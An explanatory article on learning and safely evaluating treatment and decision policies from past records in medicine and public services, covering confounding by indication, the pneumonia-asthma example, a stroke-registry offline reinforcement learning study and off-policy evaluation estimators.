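# Safely improving on human decisions with rules learned from records in medicine and public services

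## What does it mean to learn a better decision rule from past records?

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices keep records of the decisions their staff make, including who came in, what the doctor, judge or caseworker chose to do, and what happened afterwards. Researchers search these records for a rule that would have chosen better. They draw on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to learn to act from rewards. The rules cover decisions as different as what dose of a blood-pressure drug to prescribe and whether to release a defendant before trial. Usually nobody has tried a rule when it is first evaluated, so researchers use records of decisions made under some other rule to estimate how well it would have done.

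### Three cases and some vocabulary

A patient arrives at an emergency department in septic shock, which is dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. The doctor can give more intravenous fluid or start early on vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. A caseworker can offer a job seeker a place on a training course or leave them to search alone.

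Each of these is a *case*, meaning a person together with what the decision-maker knows at the time. The *action* is the option the decision-maker picks. The *outcome* is a later event that people care about and measure, such as days alive and out of hospital, a missed court date, or a job six months later. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what is known about a case.

The *behaviour policy* is how the decision-makers in the records chose their actions. Researchers describe it as the chance of each action in each situation, because similar people do not always get the same decision. In *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock*, Soni, Minturn and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 5,322 patients in 26 American intensive care units and found that 24.3% received a steroid within two days of starting vasopressors. Averaged over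 patients of all severities, the behaviour policy therefore gave about a one-in-four chance of early steroids. Researchers have to estimate the behaviour policy because no hospital writes it down.

The *baseline* is present practice, the standard that a learned policy must not fall below. It is often the same as the behaviour policy, but the two diverge as records age. The steroid records run from 2018 to 2020, so a policy that beats the doctors of 2019 may not beat today's. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome that would follow if every case got the action the policy prescribes. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from estimating that hypothetical outcome, because the records show only what happened after the actions actually taken.

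### Why anyone uses records

The obvious way to compare two policies is to assign cases to them at random and compare the outcomes. Hernán and Robins (2020), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, acknowledge the advantages of randomised trials but note that they are often unethical, impractical or too slow for the decision at hand. For example, the ARISE FLUIDS trial (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) compared early vasopressors and restricted fluids with giving more fluids first. It took 51 sites about four years, from October 2021 to November 2025, to enrol 1,000 patients for this one comparison. A policy that adjusts both treatments to each patient's blood pressure, blood tests and urine output has too many variants to test each one in a trial.

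Trials are also expensive, and their results arrive late. *From Signal to Certainty*, a July 2026 article on trials of drugs for chronic lung disease, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial (the kind regulators base approvals on) at about $19 million, and the cost of a trial with more than 1,000 participants at up to $77.2 million. *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* reports a median of 33.9 months between the midpoint of data collection and publication.

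Decision-makers also disagree with one another. Among the 115 physicians in the steroid study who had treated at least ten such patients, the share of patients given early steroids ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%. The extremes may overstate the disagreement, since some of these doctors saw few patients and some saw sicker ones. After adjusting for patient and physician characteristics, Soni and colleagues attributed 10.1% of the variation to the physician and a further 16.5% to the unit, which is modest but not trivial. The economist Mullainathan describes the same problem in courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

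This disagreement suggests room for improvement, because if similar people get different decisions, some of them may well be getting the worse one. It also makes it possible to learn from records. If every doctor had given steroids to every patient, the records would contain no information about how patients fare without them.

### The outcome nobody sees

A record contains only the outcome of the action somebody took, not what would have happened under the alternatives. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with two imaginary heart patients, Zeus and Hera, who both receive transplants. Zeus dies within five days and Hera lives. If we somehow knew that both would have been alive on day five without the operation, we could conclude that the transplant killed Zeus and made no difference to Hera's survival over those five days.

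Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one with the transplant and one without, and the effect of the transplant on that patient is the difference between the two. Only one of them ever happens, so we generally can't know the effect on any one person. Statisticians, following Paul Holland in 1986, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. With the right assumptions, though, we can estimate an average from people who got different actions, which is why the value of a policy is an average over many people.

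The gap differs between settings. A job seeker who finished the course and found work might have found it anyway. In bail cases, the outcome that matters most to the decision is whether the defendant commits a crime if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers see this outcome only for defendants the judge released.

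### Predicting an outcome is not knowing an effect

Hospitals already use many models that predict outcomes, but treating only the patients with a high predicted risk can lead to bad decisions, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) show in *The risks of risk assessment*. One of their examples is a New Zealand model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people, that estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. For a certain woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model gives a risk of 11%. For an otherwise identical woman who takes no such medication, it gives 8%.

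Nobody should advise her to stop taking the pills. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and is missing from the model. The 8% may be a good prediction for women who were not on medication, but it does not estimate what would happen to *this* woman if she came off it. The steroid records have the same problem, because the patients who got early steroids were sicker to begin with. They died in hospital more often than those who did not get them (45.7% against 32.5%), although randomised trials suggest that steroids lower short-term mortality.

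Leaving treatment out of the model does not help. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a pneumonia model whose developers hoped to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done well in the past. They had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, and sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low. *From algorithms to action* raises the general problem that an outcome model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming doctors keep making the decisions they always made, an assumption that fails once doctors use the model to decide differently.

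Checking a model's accuracy after deployment may not expose the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a medical centre that reserves a therapy with serious side effects for the patients predicted to live longest. In the example, these patients do not benefit from the therapy, and the patients who would benefit do not receive it. These untreated patients then do badly, as predicted, so the model passes its accuracy check partly because of the harm it caused.

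A decision-maker needs a separate prediction for each available action, such as the risk if we treat and the risk if we do not. Occasionally one of these predictions is nearly enough. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the judge's decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, and a defendant in jail has little opportunity to miss a court date. One prediction is not enough to decide whether to send a job seeker on a course. The people least likely to find work may be those a course helps most or those it doesn't help at all, and a prediction of who will stay unemployed doesn't show which.

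### Decisions in sequence

Bail is roughly a one-step decision, with one action and one outcome per case. In sepsis care, the doctor makes repeated decisions about the same patient, and fluid given at noon has changed the patient's condition by the time the doctor decides again at four.

Reinforcement learning breaks such a process into steps with four parts. The *state* is what is known about the patient now. The *action* is the treatment at this step. The *reward* is a number that stands for how good or bad the result is, and the *next state* is the patient's condition when the next decision falls due. For this to work, the state has to include everything in the patient's history that bears on what happens next. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a reward that sepsis researchers have used: +100 at the end if the patient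 survives, −100 if the patient dies. The value of a policy π is then the expected sum of rewards,

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. With γ set to 1, a policy under which 80% of patients survive has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

A single number at the end of a long stay gives little indication of which decisions earned it. One standard solution works backwards. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. This quantity must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state, s′:

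Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

with the maximum taken over the possible next actions a′. The program begins with rough guesses for Q, goes through the recorded steps, and moves each guess towards the right-hand side until the guesses settle. The learned policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

Ordinarily a reinforcement learning program gathers its own experience by trying an action, seeing the result and adjusting. In *offline reinforcement learning*, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the program learns from a fixed dataset that some behaviour policy produced, and nobody uses the new policy until training is over. This makes the method attractive in medicine, where one cannot let a program experiment on patients. It also removes the main safeguard against error, because the program can no longer try an action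 it overrates and learn from the bad result. If it overrates a dose no doctor ever gave, nothing in the records can correct the estimate. Because the formula always takes the maximum, the program tends to choose whichever action it overrates most.

### Three assumptions

To estimate the effects of decisions from past records, researchers must add assumptions to the data. Hernán and Robins name three that together let researchers treat records of ordinary decisions as if they came from a randomised trial. An ideal trial meets all three by design, but Hernán and Robins write that in observational data the conditions are often "heroic".

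The recorded action must be well defined (the textbook's term is consistency). "Heart transplant" can cover different treatments. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials with identical written protocols and very different death rates. In one, experienced surgeons operated on the riskiest patients. In the other, patients got whichever surgeon was available, and many high-risk patients ended up with a novice. "Training" in a welfare office's database has the same problem if it covers both a two-day workshop on writing a CV and a year of learning to weld, because an average over the two describes neither program.

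The records must also include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. If such a factor is missing, or the analysis fails to account for it, the result is *confounding*. Suppose doctors prefer to give scarce hearts to nonsmokers and the file does not mention smoking. Transplant patients will then do better partly because fewer of them smoke. Researchers can ignore factors that affect only the choice. For example, surgeons match hearts to patients by tissue type, but the records can omit it if it has no bearing on who dies. No test of the data can confirm that the records include every factor that affected both the choice and the outcome. Even if the file included smoking, the doctors may have acted on something else they noticed, and judges and caseworkers also notice a good deal when they meet someone in person.

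The third requirement is *overlap*, which means that every action the new policy would take must sometimes have been taken in similar recorded cases. If doctors always transplant patients in critical condition, the records contain no such patients who did not get a transplant, and calculation cannot replace the missing cases. Unlike confounding, a lack of overlap is often visible in the data, because researchers can count the cases. But guarding against confounding makes overlap harder to achieve, because the more facts researchers include, the more finely they divide the cases and the fewer similar ones remain to compare.

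Hernán and Robins recommend first describing the randomised trial one would have run, including who would be eligible, exactly what each group would receive, and when follow-up would start and end. The next step is to ask how closely the records can imitate that trial. For a sequence of decisions, the records have to imitate the trial well at every step.

### What "safe" means

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theoretical results, holds that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without a certificate, at a quantified level of confidence, that it improves on the status quo. The usual definition of safety asks for slightly less. A learned policy is safe if it is no worse than present practice, with a stated confidence, for a stated outcome. In symbols, with π₀ for the baseline and δ for the tolerated chance of error:

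V(π) ≥ V(π₀) with probability at least 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.05, the method that produced the policy has at most a 5% chance of delivering one that is worse than the baseline. This requirement is much weaker than finding the best possible policy. A program that copies present practice exactly would meet it without improving anything, so researchers also have to show improvement.

The statement of confidence matters because even good evidence leaves some uncertainty. In ARISE FLUIDS, a randomised trial with 963 patients in the analysis, the median patient in both groups spent 76 of the 90 days after enrolment alive and out of hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference still ran from 2.7 days worse to 2.7 days better. With records, the stated confidence usually accounts only for chance. It depends on the three assumptions and does not measure how likely they are to be true.

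The choice of outcome matters just as much. Giving more fluid was no worse than giving less when judged by days alive and out of hospital, but 5.0% of patients given more fluid had pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), against 0.6% of those given less. Whether the fluids-first strategy counts as safe relative to the other therefore depends on the outcome chosen. And because a policy's value is an average, a policy can meet the definition for patients, defendants or job seekers as a whole while leaving some group of them worse off than before.

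## Why can a worse treatment rule look better in the records?

Doctors give strong treatments mostly to the patients who worry them. Those patients die more often than others with or without the treatment, so the records show a higher death rate among treated patients. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, where the indication is the reason for prescribing. It can make a helpful drug look harmful and a policy of withholding that drug look better than current practice.

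### A drug that saves lives and looks deadly

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. A certain drug cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 8% to 5% in mild ones. The doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, which is a sensible habit, since severe patients gain more from it. The records then contain these deaths:

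| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| Everyone | 165 of 500 (33%) | 82 of 500 (16.4%) |

Under present practice 247 of the 1,000 patients die, a rate of 24.7%. If no one received the drug, 250 severe patients and 40 mild ones would die, a rate of 29% and 43 more deaths than now. Giving the drug to everyone would lower the rate to 22.5%. Anyone who sees only the bottom row will rank these three policies in the reverse order, because there the drug appears to double the risk of death. They will expect a death rate of 33% if everyone receives the drug and 16.4% if no one does, which would be 83 fewer deaths per thousand than under present practice.

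The repair is to compare severe patients with severe patients and mild with mild. The drug wins both comparisons. To estimate the death rate if nobody got the drug, an analyst takes the rate among untreated patients in each severity group and weights it by that group's share of the whole hospital:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 8% = 29%.

The same calculation for the treated patients gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. The raw figure of 16.4% was wrong because four in five untreated patients were mild cases, compared with one in two patients in the hospital overall. The correct answer depends heavily on the 100 severe patients whom the doctors left untreated. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no overlap, and the records could not supply the 50% figure for untreated severe patients.

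Suppose nobody recorded severity, so only the bottom row exists. The same four numbers could come from a different hospital, where doctors give out the drug at random and it really does double the death rate. The two hospitals' records would be identical, but withholding the drug would kill patients in the first hospital and save them in the second. Adding more patients would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Researchers can still work out a range of possible answers if they assume a limit on how strongly severity influenced the doctors' decisions, but that limit has to come from outside the records.

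Recording severity inaccurately is not much better. Suppose the chart randomly puts one patient in five in the wrong severity group. Adjusting for recorded severity then gives an estimated death rate of 19.7% if nobody gets the drug and 30.2% if everyone does. The gap is smaller than before, but giving nobody the drug still wrongly looks better. Researchers can therefore truthfully report that they adjusted for severity and still recommend the worse policy.

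### Asthma and pneumonia

In the example, a good treatment looks bad because sick people get it. A dangerous condition can also look harmless because doctors treat it intensively. The standard example, which goes back to a 1990s project in Pittsburgh, is a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

The project's aim was to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used eight methods to build models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Of the roughly 30% of test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

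One of the eight methods learned if-then rules, and *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it was tuned. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk, so the program treated a missed death as many times worse than a needless warning. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 test patients (35%) low-risk, and 15 of them died. Going by the records alone, about a third of the test patients might have stayed at home.

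However, all of these patients had been in hospital, as both papers acknowledge. Cooper and colleagues state their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not test this with the records, which included nobody treated at home. Similarly, bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

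The assumption fails for asthma. The 1995 paper lists asthma among its inputs but does not print the rule that made the project famous. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) give that rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. On one of the pneumonia datasets, they report, the program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. They attribute the pattern to treatment, since hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care.

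The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact, but it is a little less certain than that. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought it over and said it was probably right. They also suggested a second explanation, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Both are well-informed guesses by clinicians, but either would make the rule unsafe for deciding who goes home.

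The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have dealt with the asthma pattern, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Their decision looks right in hindsight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more transparent model to data from the project's 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care.

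With a transparent model, an expert can set the effect of asthma to zero or to a positive number. But that number is a medical opinion. It can't be estimated from the records, because they contain no asthma patients treated at home. Deleting the asthma column doesn't solve the problem either, as Caruana points out, because a model can still identify many of the same people from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which remain in the file.

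Cooper and colleagues proposed a better test, in which a randomly chosen group of doctors would have access to the model and the rest would not. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical. If the doctors with the model sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the other doctors' patients, that would be evidence for using it.

### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

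The pneumonia file had 46 clinical findings per patient. A study of Korean stroke patients suggests that a modern registry with hundreds of columns leaves no less room for this kind of mistake.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) analysed 44,894 patients from a registry of 20 large hospitals, all admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. Doctors had to decide which drugs to give after a stroke to prevent another. The six options were built from antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent clots in different ways, and statins, which lower cholesterol. Doctors chose dual antiplatelet therapy for 58.9% of patients and an anticoagulant alone for only 2.5%. The learned policy made two decisions per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge.

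Rhee trained policies for treating stroke patients by offline reinforcement learning. The reward came mainly from the modified Rankin scale, which grades disability three months after the stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a model of the future reward under one fixed policy. With this standard reward, the learned policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours, and the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

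Even at face value, the gain of 0.0101 is only about 6% of a point on the Rankin scale, since one point equals 0.167 in these units. Still, with a p-value of 0.0002, a less careful author could claim that the policy outperforms physicians.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were when they arrived. To test this, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 baseline facts, excluding the drugs under study. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then replaced the score in the reward with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A patient predicted to score 4 who scores 3 now counts as a success, while a patient who does well, as predicted, adds nothing to the reward. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

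| Reward used | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| The same, plus early-worsening penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Forecast removed from disability only, penalty kept | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Forecasts removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year disability | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
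| One-year disability, forecast removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

With both forecasts removed, the gain of 0.0101 fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no gain. The same happened with disability after one year, which Rhee had for 35,744 patients. A simpler method, without reinforcement learning, compares predicted outcomes with and without statins. Removing the forecast also shrank that method's estimate of the benefit by 75%, and by 90% among patients who might plausibly have received statins or not.

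Rhee calls the fault *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the outcome used as a reward partly reflects how ill the patient already was. Every policy faces the same patients on arrival, so subtracting a forecast based on baseline facts takes the same average amount from each policy's value. With a perfect evaluation, a given policy's gain over the doctors would be the same before and after the subtraction. The large swings therefore suggest that the evaluation had not properly separated severity from treatment, even with 421 patient features. Some of the swings may also reflect differences between the policies, since each reward produced its own policy.

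### Why the E-value missed it

The gain of 0.0101 had passed a popular check. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the *E-value* in 2017 to answer a natural question about any finding from records: how strong would an unrecorded factor have to be to explain the finding away? For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the invented hospital, patients on the drug died 2.01 times as often as the others, which gives an E-value of about 3.4. This means an unrecorded factor could explain away the drug's apparent harm if it were associated with both treatment and death by risk ratios of at least 3.4. Severity meets both conditions, because severe cases were four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and severity raised the risk of death more than sixfold.

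Rhee obtained an E-value of 18.37 for the stroke policy, even though the analysis had failed to remove the influence of baseline severity, which was in the records. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the prescription and the outcome to explain away a result. Very few things in medicine have links that strong, so a reader would normally find this value reassuring. But the calculation assumes that the analysis has adjusted properly for the recorded factors, so even a high E-value cannot reveal a failure to do so.

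The figure of 18.37 is also much less impressive than it looks. The formula needs a risk ratio, so Rhee converted the difference in average reward into one by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. The paper describes this step as non-standard and likely to give too high a number. An E-value of 18.37 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 9.4, but the gain was only 0.06 points on a disability scale. The conversion mostly measures how precise the estimate is, so the resulting E-value is a poor check even against unrecorded factors. Under two other assumptions about the standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 35.79 or 302.43.

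### How much the stroke study can bear

Very few of the 44,894 patients provide direct information about the learned policy. One way to evaluate a policy is to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it advises. If patient *i* gets weight *wᵢ*, the effective sample size is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². For the policy trained on the standard reward, this was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. It was this low mainly because the policy recommended an anticoagulant alone far more often than doctors did. Fitted Q-evaluation still produces an estimate, but only by extrapolating from patients who got other treatments.

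The adjustment may also have removed too much. If doctors reliably give a helpful drug to a recognisable kind of patient, a forecast based on patient type will include some of the drug's benefit, and adjusting for the forecast will remove it. Rhee puts this loss at no more than 27% of the benefit, a bound calculated for statins by assuming they help everyone equally. Correcting for it raises one of the adjusted estimates from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still very small. A real gain of that size remains possible, because the study could not reliably detect anything below about 0.006.

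Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical AI company, although the result does little to promote such products. The data come from one registry of hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves a learned policy little to improve. 98.3% of the patient features were practically the same at both decisions, so this was barely a sequential problem. The study is good evidence that a highly significant gain can vanish under a reasonable change of reward, but much weaker evidence about whether learned policies could help stroke patients elsewhere.

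### Learning from end-of-life care

Some decisions in a hospital's records aim at comfort rather than recovery. When a patient is dying, the doctors and the family may agree to stop life support. Drug doses then fall while the blood test results get worse. A program given the doses and the test results, but not the agreement, may learn to recommend less treatment when results worsen.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, think they found a model doing this, which they call *toxic mimicry*. They trained two models on the records of sepsis patients at a Boston hospital. One was a decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next dose of fluids and vasopressors from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and the reward still to come. The other, their own design, was not given the earlier doses.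 The decision transformer was better by the usual standards. Its error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the other model, and its value estimated by fitted Q-evaluation was slightly higher, at 65.29 against 63.43.

Ren and Liao then altered the patients' records to see how the recommended doses changed. Lactate builds up in the blood when circulation fails, and sepsis guidelines recommend using it to guide resuscitation. They set it to 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and left everything else as recorded. As lactate rose, their own model steadily raised treatment, by about 10% overall. The decision transformer cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and partly reversed the cut at the extreme. Its rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. On newer records from the same hospital, it also recommended lower vasopressor doses when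 falling blood pressure came with a racing heart and rising lactate than when blood pressure fell alone.

The dose cuts are a clear warning, but their cause is conjecture. The records had no labels for the goals of care, so Ren and Liao could not check whether the pattern disappears when dying patients are excluded. Raising lactate while holding every other measurement fixed also creates patients unlike any in the records, and a model may behave oddly on them for reasons unrelated to end-of-life care. Their own model differs from the decision transformer in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Its designers also wrote the tests it passed, and the lactate results come from a single training run of each model. These caveats do not make the usual scores trustworthy, since they were higher for the model that cut treatment as lactate rose.

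## How is a rule's result estimated before anyone uses it, and how does the estimate fail?

In off-policy evaluation, researchers use records of patients whose doctors made their own decisions to estimate the value of an untried policy. They can give more weight to the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy advises, or they can fit a model of how patients fare and use it to calculate what the policy would achieve. Either method can work well when there is a single decision and plenty of patients. But a stay in intensive care involves a dozen or more decisions, and over that many steps both methods can produce badly wrong estimates with narrow margins of error.

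### Reweighting the records

Take again the invented hospital with 500 severe and 500 mild cases, where doctors gave a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Suppose the new policy is never to give the drug. Only 100 of the 500 untreated patients are severe cases, so as a group they are too healthy. *Importance sampling* corrects the mixture by giving each patient the weight

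w = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s).

The numerator is the chance that the new policy would take the recorded action a in situation s, and the denominator is the chance that the doctors took it. A severe patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each untreated mild patient gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Treated patients get 0 because the new policy treats no one. With 50 deaths among untreated severe patients and 32 among untreated mild patients, the weighted total is 50 × 5 + 32 × 1.25 = 290 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 29%, which matches the comparison within severity groups.

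Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, and the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how much. Here Σw is 100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25 = 1,000, and Σw² is 100 × 25 + 400 × 1.5625 = 3,125. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 3,125 = 320, so the hospital's 1,000 records provide about as much information on this policy as 320 equally weighted ones.

For a sequence of decisions, the analyst multiplies the ratios from every step to get one weight per patient, and then averages the weighted outcomes:

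V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the total discounted reward of patient i. This is ordinary importance sampling. It is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the study. For that to hold, the analyst must know the behaviour policy, and the records must have overlap and be free of confounding. The method needs no model of the disease, but it has a very high variance.

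### Eighteen decisions in a row

Sepsis researchers usually divide the record into four-hour steps, so three days in intensive care contain 18 decisions. Suppose a policy names one dose for each situation, and doctors give that dose half the time. The chance that they match the policy at all 18 steps is 0.5¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. The expected number of full matches in a database of 17,000 admissions is therefore 0.065, so there will probably be none.

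With no matches, every weight is zero, and ordinary importance sampling estimates any policy's value as 0. If one patient matches, that patient gets a weight of 262,144. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimate is then about +1,542 if the patient survived and −1,542 if the patient died, even though any policy's true value must lie between −100 and +100. The estimates would average to the true value across all possible databases, but a researcher has only one database.

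*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias when few patients were treated as the policy would treat them. Suppose the invented hospital had only one untreated patient on file. The estimate for the no-drug policy would be that patient's outcome, and the patient would be a mild case four times out of five. The bias disappears as the number of matching patients grows.

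*Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later treatment cannot change an earlier result:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,₀:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ.

This reduces the variance when some rewards arrive before the end, as they might in diabetes care if every day of good blood sugar counted. It changes nothing when the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, because the formula is then the same as the ordinary one. Analysts can also combine the two ideas and rescale the weights at every step, as *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) does for sepsis.

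Matches are also rare in real records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a sepsis policy from a large intensive care database and looked for matches among 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 had unusually short stays, at 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the policy and the doctors to disagree. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

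One common remedy is to evaluate a slightly randomised version of the policy, so that no patient's weight is exactly zero. Shorter time steps make the problem worse. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same intensive care stays. The effective sample size of their candidate policies reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Analysts therefore have less evidence for judging policies that react quickly to a patient's condition.

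### Modelling the outcome instead

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need patients who match the policy from start to finish. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, by repeatedly fitting

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)],

with the sum taken over the possible next actions a′. This is the recursion used to learn a policy, except that an average over the actions the policy would take replaces the maximum. The estimated value is the average of Q over the patients' starting states, again using the policy's own choices. In effect, the method joins a step from one patient to the next step from another patient in a similar state.

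The estimates are stable but can be consistently wrong. If doctors rarely gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, the model has to extrapolate from other doses or other patients, and more data of the same kind will not correct the resulting error. Model-based evaluation, a closely related method that fits a simulator of patients and runs the policy inside it, has the same weakness.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from the model's answer and use importance weights to correct it. For each patient they compute

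V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗ w₀:ₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

and then average over patients. Here V̂(s) is the model's Q averaged over the policy's choices in state s. The bracket is the difference between what followed a step and what the model predicted. If the model is right, these differences average out to zero and errors in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's errors. Either one is enough, hence the name. In a long sequence both are usually somewhat wrong, and the correction relies on the same extreme weights as before.

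| Method | What has to be right | How it usually errs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | The behaviour policy | Very high variance |
| Weighted importance sampling | The behaviour policy | Bias with few matches, and still high variance |
| Per-decision importance sampling | The behaviour policy | High variance, less if rewards come early |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The model of future reward | Bias |
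| Doubly robust | Either the behaviour policy or the model | High variance if weights are extreme, bias if both are wrong |

All five also need overlap and freedom from confounding.

### Which estimator to believe

In an early test of these methods, Gottesman and colleagues split the records of 19,275 sepsis patients at random into training and test sets 50 times. Each time, they learned a policy and evaluated it with per-decision importance sampling, a doubly robust estimator, and a weighted version of each. The two unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A model-based estimate was stable but far too optimistic. It reached 70, when a value of 50 would already mean that no patients died, at current lengths of stay.

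The weighted estimators gave plausible but contradictory results. The learned policy looked better than the doctors under the weighted doubly robust estimator. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, it had no advantage, and the best policy appeared to be never giving any patient fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for either, and they were already at low risk.

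Researchers cannot tell from real records which estimator is right, because they don't know the policies' true values. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a simulator of sepsis patients, in which they could calculate every policy's true value. They trained 96 candidate policies and measured how well each estimator ranked them, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ordering. Fitted Q-evaluation scored 0.89, weighted importance sampling 0.74 and the model-based method 0.66. A weighted doubly robust estimator scored lowest, at 0.64, although it combined fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling.

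This is a good reason to prefer fitted Q-evaluation for ranking candidate rules, but a weaker reason to trust its estimates. The simulated doctors chose among eight treatments at random, so every treatment was well represented in every kind of patient, and the doctors knew nothing about patients that was missing from the records. Real doctors choose far more selectively. Tang and Wiens list several of these limits.

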